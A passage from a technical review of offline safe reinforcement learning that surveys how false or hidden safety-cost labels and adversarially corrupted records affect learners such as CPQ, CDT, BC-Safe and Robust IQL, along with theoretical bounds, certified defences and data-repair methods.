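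CPQ may also perform worse after almost any change to its data. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of trajectories without falsifying any, the safety of CPQ and BCQ-Lag depended noticeably on dataset size, while CDT performed well with sparse data. Relabelling unsafe trajectories as safe both removes correct examples of unsafe behaviour and adds false examples of safe behaviour. A tester could separate these effects by deleting the trajectories in one run and relabelling the same ones in another. If deletion did as much damage, the false labels would not be the main cause.

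Comparing the suites' averages doesn't settle the matter either, because it cannot separate the effect of state size from that of episode length. In twelve of the SafetyGymnasium tasks, each state consists of 60 to 88 numbers and an episode can last 1,000 steps. BulletSafetyGym states have 7 to 34 numbers, and episodes last at most 500 steps. With more numbers per state, a neural network can more easily fit an outlier as a special case, and longer episodes give a critic's errors more steps to accumulate.

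BC-All would make a good control because a filter that changes only rewards and costs leaves its training examples untouched. Any difference between its results at 0 and 10 percent would come from randomness in training and evaluation. The size of that difference would give a rough idea of how much another learner's results must change before randomness is an unlikely explanation.

BC-Safe needs a different control because relabelling also enlarges its training set. In the invented log, 70 outliers increase the set from 300 drives to 370, and more data often lowers cost. Haroon and Fleming address a similar problem by comparing their selection method with random selections of the same size. A tester could likewise compare the contaminated set of 370 drives with a set of 370 truly safe ones, or remove 70 safe drives from the contaminated set to keep the total at 300.

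### Tests from 2026

Recent experiments on offline safe learning have mostly changed the data in ways other than corrupting the labels. Haroon and Fleming compared learners using correct labels and five seeds per task, two more than the benchmark used.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a robustness test that deletes trajectories from DSRL datasets, keeping only the 10 to 30 percent with the lowest rewards. RCDT, the return-conditioned model proposed in the paper, earned the highest reward in most settings at a cost similar to CDT's, while behaviour cloning often had much higher costs. These results show how the learners perform with few good examples, but not whether RCDT would copy an unsafe trajectory that appeared excellent.

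Software for robustness research has a similar gap. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark of robust reinforcement learning methods, includes offline learners and learners with cost constraints, but its methods that combine robustness with safety constraints learn online, where a policy can collect new cost data.

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) reports the closest recent test, which uses a simulated highway and BCQ-Lag. Each trajectory carries at most one harm label, a stop label at a single step, and the method infers the costs of the other steps. One version of the test moves the label by up to 15 steps in either direction. Another reverses the labels of a random 20 percent of trajectories, so unsafe trajectories lose their stop label and safe ones gain one at a random step. The cost limit stays at the value chosen on clean data so that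 retuning cannot hide the damage.

In the invented log, a 20 percent reversal would on average make 140 unsafe drives look safe and 60 safe drives look unsafe. Of the 380 drives that then looked safe, 37 percent would be unsafe, nearly twice the highest share in the DSRL example. This is a severe test for a learner that clones apparently safe drives. It may be milder than it seems for a cost critic, because the 60 false alarms push its estimates up while the 140 omissions push them down. The random selection also gives no preference to the fast, reckless drives most likely to win step 3 of CDT's algorithm.

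## How much corruption any learner can survive

The outlier tests show how particular learners fail, but a better learner might have handled the same false records. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved a limit that holds for every offline learner. The theorem concerns rewards, so applying it to safety labels takes some care.

### A limit for every learner

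The corruption model starts with *N* clean transitions. An adversary inspects them all and replaces up to ε*N* with any transitions it likes, changing the state, action, reward and next state. The learner receives the resulting data without knowing which records are false. The invented log of 1,000 drives has 600,000 one-second steps, so at ε = 0.005 the adversary may replace 3,000 of them, which could be five whole drives or three seconds of every drive.

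Zhang and colleagues assume that *d* known numbers, or features, describe each state-action pair, and that expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of those features. In the simplest case each pair has a feature of its own, and *d* is just the number of pairs. Let *H* be the number of steps in an episode, π* the best policy and π̂ the learned one. For any learner, there is some problem and some way of corrupting the data for which

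$$R(\pi^*)-R(\hat\pi)=\Omega(dH\varepsilon)$$

where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". The limit holds even if the adversary changes only rewards. It also holds if the learner can choose how often each pair appears in the data, as long as it chooses before knowing the problem.

The proof compares two situations that produce the same records. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, each with 1 percent of the records, and an adversary can change a fraction ε = 0.5 percent of all records. If it concentrates on one pair, it can change half of that pair's records. Suppose that pair is driving down a side street, which earns a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while the main road earns 0.25 on average. The adversary changes every 1 for the side street to 0. The log is then the same as an uncorrupted log from a side street that always earns 0.

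A learner that follows the log takes the main road and loses 0.25 per step if the log is false. If it takes the side street instead, it loses 0.25 per step when the log is accurate. Choosing between the roads by coin toss loses an average of 0.125 per step in either case, and no policy can do better in both. In the proof, the program repeats its choice for most of the episode, which produces the factor *H*. Over 20 steps, a loss of 0.125 per step adds up to 2.5.

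The side street might by chance have more records, or more 1s, than the adversary can change. Zhang and colleagues account for this and show that the deception works with probability at least 1/4.

The factor *d* arises because the adversary can concentrate its corruption on one pair. If *d* pairs are recorded equally often, it can falsify a share *d*ε of the records of any one of them. With 1,000 such pairs, corrupting 0.1 percent of all records is enough to falsify every record of one pair. If some pairs are recorded less often than others, falsifying the rarest takes even fewer. Robust statistics has methods for estimating a single average whose error does not grow with the dimension of the data, but an offline learner has to estimate many averages from one pool of records, and the adversary can target any one of them.

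### More data and better coverage

Collecting more data shrinks the random error in the average but does not remove the gap, because half of the side street's records can still be false. With 100,000 records in total, the side street has 1,000, of which 500 can be false. With 10 million, it has 100,000, of which 50,000 can be false.

Better coverage does help. Zhang and colleagues give a method that works backwards from the last step of the episode, each time fitting a regression that tolerates outliers to the reward plus the estimated future value. They first assume that the data cover every combination of features to at least a degree ξ. With one feature per pair, ξ is the share of records belonging to the rarest pair. Up to a constant, the loss is then at most

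$$\sqrt{\frac{(\sigma+H)^2H^3\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\xi^2N}}+\frac{(\sigma+H)H^2}{\xi}\,\varepsilon$$

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and poly(*d*) is a polynomial in *d*. The first term vanishes as *N* grows and the second does not. With 100 equally recorded pairs, ξ is 0.01 and ε/ξ is 0.5, the false half again. If the rarest pair had only 0.1 percent of the records, ε/ξ would be 5 and the guarantee would be empty. The best possible coverage is ξ = 1/*d*, which makes the second term roughly *H*³*d*ε when the reward noise is small. That matches the lower limit except for the power of *H*. The method also works without knowing ε, provided the regression does.

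### Why the learner must know ε

Real logs rarely cover everything, so Zhang and colleagues also consider data that cover only the policy one hopes to match. They measure this coverage with κ. In the simplest case, κ is the largest ratio, across state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the log. If the policy turns left in 10 percent of steps and left turns make up 2 percent of the log, κ is at least 5.

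With such data, the learner has to be pessimistic and subtract a penalty from the estimated value of poorly recorded actions. The size of the penalty depends on ε because it must allow for false records as well as scarce ones. The loss that remains with unlimited data then grows with √(κε) instead of ε. At ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which is ten times as large. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a tighter penalty could improve this rate.

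They also prove that any learner must know ε in this setting. Suppose a log contains two actions with rewards of 0 or 1. The rare action makes up 2 percent of the records and averages 0.75, while the common one averages 0.5. If the log is uncorrupted, the rare action is better. But an adversary with ε = 0.01 could have produced the same log by changing half of the rare action's records from 0 to 1. In that case, the rare action's true average is 0.25, and the common action is better.

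A learner whose error disappears on clean data must pick the rare action, because the log might be clean. If the log is corrupted, it loses 0.25. A learner that assumes ε = 0.01 can infer that the rare action may be worth only 0.25 and pick the common one, but it loses 0.25 if the log is clean. If the rare action makes up just 1 percent of the records, the adversary can rewrite all of them. The possible loss then rises to 0.5, and more data on the common action would not reduce it.

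An online learner could resolve doubt about a rare action by trying it a few hundred times. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) gives a lower bound on error for online learning that is proportional to ε and to the effective length of an episode, with no factor of *d*. Nobody has shown that an online learner can reach that bound without extra help. An offline learner must get ε from outside the log, for instance from someone who checks a sample of records by hand.

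### Neural networks and very many features

Linear features describe most modern learners poorly. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, extend the theory to general function classes, which can include neural networks. They replace the fraction ε with a total amount of corruption, ζ. To calculate ζ, they measure how much corruption changes the expected reward plus future value at each step, and add up the sizes of these changes over all *n* recorded episodes. Ten errors of 1 therefore count the same as a thousand errors of 0.01. The adversary acts while the data are being collected, so a false next state also changes the rest of the trajectory.

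Their method gives less weight to records that are unlike the rest of the data, because a single false record of that kind can move an estimate a long way. Its loss is of order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln \mathcal N}{Cn}}+\frac{\zeta}{Cn}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here 𝒩 measures the size of the function class, and *C* measures how well the data tell any two candidate functions apart. A fixed amount of corruption therefore becomes harmless as the log grows. If a fixed share of the records is false, ζ grows in proportion to *n* and the second term never shrinks. Ye and colleagues prove a matching lower limit for linear problems.

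The result assumes that the function class contains the true value function and any function obtained by working back one step from a future value. It also assumes that the learner knows ζ. Ye and colleagues leave the case of unknown ζ open, and in their experiments they tuned the setting that depends on ζ.

When there are more features than records, any bound that grows with the number of features, *d*, is useless. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) assumes that only *s* of the *d* features affect rewards and transitions, though the learner doesn't know which. The adversary may rewrite a share ε of whole trajectories, and the data need only cover the best policy.

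The usual penalty on each action fails in this setting. Without knowing the relevant features, the learner must guard against every possible set of them, and the penalty becomes so large that it swamps the estimates. Tran and colleagues avoid this by fixing a policy first and then looking for the lowest value it could plausibly have from the starting state. The learner improves the policy against that value and repeats. With enough data, the remaining loss is of order

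$$H^3\sqrt{\kappa s\varepsilon}$$

up to logarithmic factors, so the number of relevant features has replaced the total number. This doesn't contradict the earlier limit, whose worst case has a separate feature for every pair and needs all of them to describe the transitions.

The regression behind this bound is too slow for large problems. A faster one replaces √ε in the bound with the fourth root of ε, which at ε = 0.01 is 0.32 instead of 0.1. Even with the faster regression, one step of the algorithm has no known efficient solution. The table compares what the main results require.

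| Result | What the data must cover | Must know the amount of corruption? | Remaining loss grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, full coverage | All combinations of features | No | ε |
| Zhang and colleagues, partial coverage | The policy to be matched | Yes | √ε |
| Ye and colleagues | Enough to tell candidate functions apart | Yes | ζ/*n* |
| Tran and colleagues, slow regression | The best policy | Yes | √ε |
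| Tran and colleagues, fast regression | The best policy | Yes | Fourth root of ε |

Other researchers have studied the same kind of corruption in other settings. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, find an error of order √ε when a policy changes its own environment, as when a recommender system changes its users' tastes. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers several learners that train on people's judgements.

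### From rewards to costs

These theorems bound lost reward. There seems to be no published equivalent for false costs in a fixed log, and the closest results are for learners that can act in their environment.

*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner that acts for *T* episodes while an adversary shifts the true rewards and costs. If *C* is the total size of the shifts, both the lost reward and the total constraint violation are of order √*T* + *C*, where safe episodes do not offset unsafe ones in the violation total. With 10,000 episodes and *C* = 50, the total violation would be around 150, or 0.015 per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same rate for violations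 in a simpler problem without states, where *C* counts only shifts in the costs.

In both papers, the learner observes the true costs of its actions. When violations are hidden, the true costs stay the same and only the recorded costs are wrong.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies a setting closer to that of a false harm label. Each trajectory gets one yes-or-no label, which an adversary may flip after seeing the correct answer. But this learner also chooses its own trajectories, and it needs an upper bound on the number of flips.

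The argument about two identical logs also applies to costs. Suppose driving down the side street breaks a safety rule half the time, and an adversary erases those costs by changing 0.5 percent of all records. A policy that stays there for 20 steps has a true cost return of 10 but a recorded one of 0. If the cost limit is 5, the policy incurs twice the allowed cost, and a learner cannot detect the violation from any amount of similar data.

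However, a learner that knows some other action is safe can avoid the side street and stay safe, whether or not the log is corrupted. It gives up reward if the side street was harmless. So the argument rules out being both safe and close to the best reward in every case, but it does not make violations unavoidable.

How cautious such a learner must be depends on how often the log contains an action. Suppose each step costs 0 or 1 and the only errors are false cost entries. If an action makes up a share ν of the records and has a recorded average cost *ĉ*, then, leaving sampling error aside, its true average cost is at most

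$$\hat c+\frac{\varepsilon}{\nu}$$

and never more than 1. At ε = 0.005, an action with 20 percent of the records could be hiding an extra cost of 0.025 per step, and one with 1 percent could be hiding 0.5. CPQ's practice of rating unfamiliar actions as over the limit is a crude version of this rule. Applying the rule properly again requires knowing ε.

Violations are often rare, so corrupting a small fraction of the records can hide all of them. In the invented driving log, 3.7 percent of steps record a violation, so ε = 0.037 would be enough to erase every one. In a log where only one step in a thousand is harmful, ε = 0.001 would be enough, and most people would call a log with that error rate clean.

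These are worst cases. If 0.5 percent of the cost entries were set to zero at random, the side street's average cost would fall only from 0.5 to about 0.4975. But a missing distance sensor concentrates errors much as an adversary would.

Ye and colleagues corrupted the rewards in data from a simulated running robot. An ordinary offline learner called SAC-N scored 7,358 when the errors were random and −56 when they were adversarial. The two datasets may have contained different amounts of corruption, so the choice of which records to corrupt may not explain the whole drop. Adversarial errors weren't always worse. When the next states were corrupted instead of the rewards, Ye and colleagues' own method scored 4,144 with adversarial errors and 1,425 with random ones. Still, a learner's ability to survive random errors is weak evidence that it would survive adversarial ones.

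It is also unclear how far these results apply to BC-Safe. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the factor *d* is unavoidable in imitation learning, where the learner has no rewards to estimate.

### Certificates for a limited number of changes

Worst-case theorems show how the loss scales, usually with unknown constants. A certificate is a numerical guarantee that, for a particular dataset and learner, the result will stay within a stated range no matter how an adversary changes up to *r* records.

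One way to get a certificate is to divide the trajectories into separate groups, train a policy on each and let the policies vote on every action. A false trajectory can affect only the policy trained on its group. If 40 of 50 policies vote to brake and 10 vote to accelerate, changing 14 trajectories can't reverse the decision, because the vote would still be at least 26 to 24. COPA (Wu et al., 2022) uses this method. To certify a total reward, it has to search all the trajectories that different votes could lead to, which is possible only in short, deterministic tasks with a limited set of actions.

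Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy instead. This technique, designed to protect personal data, adds carefully measured noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the outcome. Let ℓ be the privacy loss for *r* changed records, which rises with *r* and falls with more noise. If the total reward always lies between 0 and *b*, a policy π̃ trained on the changed data satisfies

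$$R(\tilde\pi)\ge e^{-\ell}\big(R(\pi)-b\delta\big)$$

where π is the policy trained on the original data and δ is a small constant from the definition of privacy. A privacy loss of 0.1 guarantees about 90 percent of the original reward, and a loss of 0.69 guarantees about half. A related definition, Rényi differential privacy, gave stronger guarantees throughout the experiments.

A second certificate covers single decisions. Liu, Cullen and colleagues trained 50 noisy policies and let them vote. An action is certified if it would still win after the largest shift in votes that the privacy guarantee allows. They compared their method with COPA on two Atari games at similar levels of reward. In Freeway, decisions could withstand changes to 58.7 trajectories on average, against 10.1 for COPA. In Breakout, the figures were 7.6 and 6.6.

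The method guaranteed that total reward would fall by less than half with up to 7.17 percent of trajectories changed in Freeway (about 70 of 976) and 2.05 percent in Breakout (about 75 of 3,648). Liu, Cullen and colleagues give COPA's figures as 0.008 and 0.0075 percent, but the comparison is rough. Those percentages come to less than one trajectory in datasets of this size, so they presumably refer to larger ones. COPA also certifies the reward of a particular short run, while the new method certifies the average over all runs.

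The noise lowered the average Freeway score on clean data from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9. In Breakout, the highest noise level lowered the score from 385 to 268 for one learner and from 389 to 103 for another. The method also worked on a simulated running robot with continuous actions, using implicit Q-learning, an offline learner with its own robustness theorem.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues certify rewards and the stability of actions. But their proof applies to any bounded quantity, so the same reasoning gives an upper bound on the cost return:

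$$C(\tilde\pi)\le e^{\ell}\,C(\pi)+b\delta$$

with *b* now the highest possible cost return. If the policy trained on correct records had a cost return of 8 and the privacy loss were 0.1, false records could raise the cost to about 8.8, still within a limit of 10. At a privacy loss of 0.69 it could reach 16. BC-Safe would suit this approach because it judges each trajectory separately, so one false label adds or removes only one training example.

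An offline user would still lack the starting figure, *C*(π). Liu, Cullen and colleagues estimated the corresponding reward from 500 test runs, which a hospital or a car company may be unable to do safely. A stable policy can also be unsafe. Most of the learners in the DSRL comparison exceeded the cost limit on correct data, and a certificate would guarantee only that false records could not make them much worse. Haroon and Fleming instead certify the unsafe fraction of the training set itself.

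In the driving log without distance sensors, 10 percent of the drives had hidden violations. The method could not cover that large a share in either game, even with a guarantee that allowed the loss of half the reward.

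## Training methods and data repair that reduce the damage

Methods without a certificate may still reduce the damage from false records, either by changing how the learner trains or by repairing the data first. Researchers have tested most of these methods on corrupted states, actions and rewards. Of those described here, only CDT's two protections come with a test on false cost labels, so applying the others to hidden violations requires some extrapolation.

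### Robust IQL

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates *Q*, the future reward expected from taking an action in a state, and *V*, the future reward expected from the state itself. It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(β(*Q* − *V*)), where β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. With β = 1, an action whose *Q* is one unit above *V* gets a weight of 2.7, and an action whose *Q* is one unit below *V* gets 0.37. A false reward can change how closely the policy copies an action, but the policy still learns only from actions in the log.

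Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*, found that IQL is fairly robust to corrupted data, mainly because of its imitation step. They added random noise to 30 percent of the transitions in several datasets. IQL performed better than most other learners when the noise was in the states, actions or rewards, but did badly when it was in the next states.

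They also proved a limit on how much value IQL loses. The part of the limit that comes from corruption is

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

where *R*max is the largest possible reward in one step, γ is the factor by which the learner discounts each later step, *M* measures coverage, ζ is the total corruption and *N* is the number of transitions. As in the result of Ye and colleagues, this term shrinks to zero only if total corruption grows more slowly than the data.

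The limit is also very loose. At γ = 0.99, the fraction in front of the square root is 20,000 times *R*max. If rewards are never negative, no policy can lose more than 100 times *R*max, so the limit is informative only when *M*ζ/*N* is below about 1 in 40,000. The proof also assumes that the correct value function is known, but false rewards and next states do much of their harm while that function is being learned.

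Yang and colleagues made three changes to IQL and called the result Robust IQL. The simplest is observation normalisation, which rescales every state variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that variables with large values don't dominate the others. Earlier researchers had found little benefit from it on clean data, but it helped on corrupted data.

The second change concerns the errors that *Q* learns from. IQL trains *Q* to match the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state. If the next state is false, that target can be wildly wrong, and squaring the error gives it enormous influence. Robust IQL replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which for an error *x* is

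$$\ell_\delta(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x^2}{2\delta} & \text{if } |x|\le\delta\\[2mm] |x|-\dfrac{\delta}{2} & \text{if } |x|>\delta\end{cases}$$

For errors larger than δ, the loss grows linearly, so with δ = 1, an error of 100 has no more influence on the estimate than an error of 1.

The third change is to how *Q* is estimated. Ordinary IQL trains two networks and uses the lower estimate. This safeguard gives corrupted records lower values, because the networks' estimates tend to differ on them. When next states are false, however, repeatedly taking the minimum keeps lowering the values until training breaks down. Robust IQL instead trains a larger ensemble of networks and uses a chosen quantile of their estimates. With five networks, the 0.25 quantile lies about half a standard deviation below the mean, compared with about 1.2 for the minimum, according to an approximation that Yang and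 colleagues give for normally distributed estimates.

The main test corrupted 30 percent of the transitions in data from three simulated locomotion tasks. It corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states one at a time, which gave twelve settings. Adversarial corruption used a trained value function to find damaging changes to states, actions and next states, and reversed the signs of rewards. In the table, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. CQL and EDAC are learners designed to underestimate the value of unfamiliar actions.

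| Learner | Score, random corruption | Drop from clean data | Score, adversarial corruption | Drop from clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| Robust IQL | 60.0 | 17.0% | 56.2 | 22.0% |

Robust IQL improved on IQL most when the next states were false. On the walking task with random corruption, IQL scored 17.7 and Robust IQL scored 78.2. Yang and colleagues also corrupted all four elements together and removed Robust IQL's changes to IQL one at a time. Removing the Huber loss hurt performance most.

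Cloning's loss of only 0.4 percent overstates its robustness. Its score was already low, and in half the settings the corruption affected only rewards or next states, which cloning does not use. Corrupted cost labels could still affect BC-Safe, because it uses them to choose which trajectories to clone.

### Would a robust cost critic help?

A cost critic could use the same Huber loss, although Yang and colleagues did not test it on false costs. In the earlier example, where one in ten records of a bad habit shows a cost of 5 instead of 30, an ordinary average gives 27.5. The Huber loss with δ = 1 gives about 29.9, so it almost removes the effect of the false record.

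Now suppose a manoeuvre is usually harmless but leads to a cost of 30 one time in ten, and every record is correct. The true average is 3, but the Huber loss gives about 0.11 because it treats the real accidents as outliers. If the cost limit were 1, a critic trained this way would put the manoeuvre well under the limit, although its expected cost is three times the limit. This could be a serious problem because safety violations are often rare and severe.

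Yang and colleagues prove that Huber estimates approach the correct values as data accumulate, even when the noise has infinite variance. But they assume that the noise averages to zero. Hidden violations break this assumption, because every error makes the cost look lower.

The critic should also use an upper quantile of the ensemble's cost estimates, because the cautious estimate is high for costs rather than low as it is for rewards. This would help where the networks disagree. If every record from one depot omits the cost of following too closely, all the networks can learn the same false figure, and the spread between their estimates will not reveal the error.

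### Sequence models and small datasets

Robust IQL performs worse when data are scarce. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on small datasets, including locomotion data cut to a tenth of the trajectories and robotic-hand data cut to a hundredth. With 30 percent of the data randomly corrupted, Robust IQL averaged a score of 29.3, slightly below plain cloning at 31.1. The ordinary Decision Transformer averaged 45.1 without special protection.

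Their Robust Decision Transformer adds three protections. During training, embedding dropout randomly sets some of the numbers in the network's internal representation of each input to zero, so that the model can't rely too heavily on any one of them. The model also learns to predict rewards as well as actions, and gives less weight to entries it predicts badly. If *d* is the prediction error, the weight is

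$$w=e^{-kd^2}$$

where *k* is a tuning constant. With *k* = 1, an error of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gets 0.02. Finally, the method treats an action or reward with an exceptionally large error as corrupted and permanently replaces it with the model's prediction. It leaves the states alone, because they contain too many numbers to correct reliably.

The Robust Decision Transformer averaged 57.8 under random corruption and had the best score in 24 of 27 settings. Under adversarial corruption it averaged 54.3, against 41.7 for the ordinary Decision Transformer and 30.1 for Robust IQL. Its biggest advantage was with adversarial changes to actions, where it scored 45.3 and the ordinary version scored 22.1. Of its three protections, the weighting seemed to contribute most, but none did as well alone as all three together.

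After training the policies on corrupted data, Xu, Yang and colleagues also disturbed the states the policies received while acting. The Robust Decision Transformer remained stable under disturbances that substantially lowered the scores of the ordinary Decision Transformer and Robust IQL. This matters for a car that still has the faulty sensor that corrupted its log. However, the test covered only faulty states, and CDT also needs correct costs while it acts.

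The experiments corrupted only states, actions and rewards in the training data. To handle hidden violations, CDT could learn to predict costs in the same way. If most speeding seconds in the driving log have a cost of 1, a speeding second with a cost of 0 should produce a large prediction error. The method could then change the entry to 1 and recalculate the cost still allowed at the earlier steps.

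But it could also erase records of real harm. A rare kind of collision would be hard to predict, so its correct cost of 1 might look like an error and become 0. A safer rule might raise suspicious costs but never lower them, though this would cause more false alarms.

### Sharpness-aware training

Another approach changes only the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, suggest that corrupted data lead training to "sharp" solutions, where a small change in the weights causes a large increase in the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for flatter solutions.

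Each update has two steps. The optimiser first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss *L* fastest:

$$\theta'=\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}$$

It then calculates the gradient at θ′ and uses it to update the original weights θ. This takes about twice the computation of an ordinary update. Xu and Chen used this method only for the network that estimates *V*. In a trial on one task, using it for the policy or for *Q* alone made the results worse.

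In the experiments, either the states alone or a mixture of states, actions and rewards were corrupted. The average score of IQL rose from 34.5 to 44.4 under random corruption and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial corruption. The average score of Robust IQL rose less, from 34.0 to 39.5 under random corruption and from 38.2 to 40.1 under adversarial corruption.

Robust IQL got worse in four of its twelve settings, although Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent. On the hopping task with an adversarial mixture, its score fell from 60.4 to 49.8. Xu and Chen ran each setting only three times and chose ρ separately for each task, with values from 0.1 to 1. Someone working from a fixed log would have trouble choosing ρ without running the policy.

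Xu and Chen did not test costs. Flatter solutions might keep a cost critic from fitting a few scattered false records, but they would do little about an omission repeated across a whole depot, because that false pattern would be common in the data.

### When staying near the data keeps a policy safe

Ordinary offline learners can be robust even without these changes. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in dozens of datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. Some policies trained on the wrong rewards made the robot hop better and stay upright longer than it did in the logged data.

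A pessimistic learner gives a low value to actions that lead outside the data. In the hopping task, an episode stops when the robot falls, so the data has no records of what happens after a fall. The learner therefore avoids falling even if the recorded rewards don't encourage it to stay upright. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody gave it. The hidden cost in this problem is

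$$c_\mu(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the data never contain action } a \text{ in state } s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the learner maximises the recorded reward while keeping this cost close to zero. A safety guarantee follows. If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can remain within the data, then the learned policy will very probably visit only safe states, even with the wrong rewards.

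Li and colleagues tested this on the SafetyGymnasium data in DSRL. They deleted every transition with a cost above zero, then trained ATAC and PSPI, two pessimistic learners that don't use costs. On the eight tasks with a simple "point" robot, ATAC stayed within the cost limit on five and PSPI on three. For comparison, the best published result for each task from learners other than behaviour cloning, most of them designed for safety, was within the limit on four. ATAC far exceeded the limit on the two circling tasks, with normalised costs of 2.79 and 4.45.

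Deleting a recorded violation leaves a gap in the data, which a pessimistic learner tries to avoid. But this filter can't find a violation whose cost is missing. If the log records a second of speeding with a cost of zero, that second stays in the data and the learner treats it as safe. The guarantee then no longer applies, because it requires all the recorded states to be safe.

Li and colleagues saw a visible form of this problem with the hopping and walking robots. Recorded falls make falling part of the data, so a fallen robot can stay down indefinitely. They therefore removed the final transitions, which recorded the falls, before training on wrong rewards, but nobody knows which transitions to remove when the violations are hidden.

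Pessimism still gives some protection against isolated hidden violations. One learner that Li and colleagues analyse subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√*n* from the value of an action with *n* records, so a manoeuvre with four records gets ten times the penalty of a manoeuvre with 400. The learner might therefore still avoid a reckless driver's rare stunt, but it would hardly penalise a common habit that the sensors failed to record as a violation.

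The effect also depends on how people collected the data. In the running task, every episode has the same length, even when the runner does badly. In most cases, policies trained there on wrong rewards did no better than the recorded behaviour. Varied datasets also needed better rewards, because they offered many ways to stay within the data, some of them bad. This complicates the usual advice to improve coverage, since more varied driving data can show a learner better routes but also more unsafe behaviour to copy.

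Li and colleagues warn that changing the rewards may not easily correct a harmful bias in the data. If nearly every driver in a log follows too closely, a cautious learner has few examples of keeping a safe distance and may follow too closely even with corrected rewards. Their experiments with wrong rewards used datasets without cost labels, and their safety test used correct cost labels, so neither shows how quickly safety would decline as more violations became hidden.

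### CDT's two protections

CDT needs protection because its extra training examples can include many copies of one mislabelled trajectory. Liu and colleagues tested two remedies on the drone dataset with false cost labels.

Sampling-based association changes which trajectory each extra example copies. Instead of always copying the trajectory with the highest reward within the cost target, CDT chooses at random among trajectories near it on the cost-reward plot. If *D* is a trajectory's distance from the best one and *b* is a positive constant, the chance of choosing it is proportional to

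$$\frac{1}{D+b}$$

If the best trajectory is a planted outlier whose only neighbours are two safe flights at distances of 1 and 3, and *b* = 1, CDT would choose the outlier 57 percent of the time instead of every time. The outlier also stays in the dataset as an ordinary training record.

The density filter divides the cost-reward plot into a grid and deletes trajectories in cells that contain very few. It can remove an outlier completely, but it treats unusual trajectories as false. In the drone data, it deleted some genuine flights with high costs and low rewards.

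The table gives the normalised cost for each method, with reward in brackets on a scale of 0 to 100. On the clean dataset, CDT had a cost of 0.58 and a reward of 63.6.

| Outlier share | Sampling-based association | Density filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.78 (63.5) | 0.70 (62.4) |
| 0.4% | 0.43 (63.1) | 0.72 (62.7) |
| 1% | 0.31 (68.1) | 0.99 (60.9) |
| 1.5% | 0.68 (62.6) | 0.75 (67.6) |
| 2% | 0.86 (58.8) | 1.32 (64.3) |

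CDT stayed within the limit in nine of the ten cases, exceeding it only with the density filter at an outlier share of 2 percent. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the safety came from the protections, because there are no results for unprotected CDT at the same outlier shares.

The results are also noisy. With sampling-based association, the cost at an outlier share of 1 percent was about half the cost on clean data, even though false safety labels are unlikely to have made the policy safer. Each figure averages only three training runs on one task, so the difference between 0.86 and 1.32 at 2 percent is weak evidence that sampling is the better method.

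Undetected outliers may not explain the density filter's failure either. Liu and colleagues plot the filtered dataset at 2 percent, and the outliers are gone. The loss of genuine high-cost flights could have contributed, since CDT learns from them how behaviour changes with the cost target. The failure could also be due to chance. A run that deleted the same number of genuine flights from the clean dataset would help distinguish these explanations.

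Liu and colleagues suggest two further filters but report no results for them. One estimates how likely each recorded transition is and discards the least likely trajectories. This might catch lucky runs in an unpredictable environment, but it would miss a relabelled flight, because the drone did make those movements and only the recorded cost is false.

The other filter counts how many extra examples copy each trajectory and discards any trajectory that accounts for too many, such as 80 out of 100. This helps because a single outlier harms CDT mainly by being copied into many extra examples. In the invented drone example, the mislabelled flight accounted for about 65 percent of the extra examples, so a 50 percent threshold would catch it but an 80 percent threshold would not. A low threshold could also remove a safe flight that really was excellent, especially in a small dataset with few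 comparable flights.

### Repairing corrupted records

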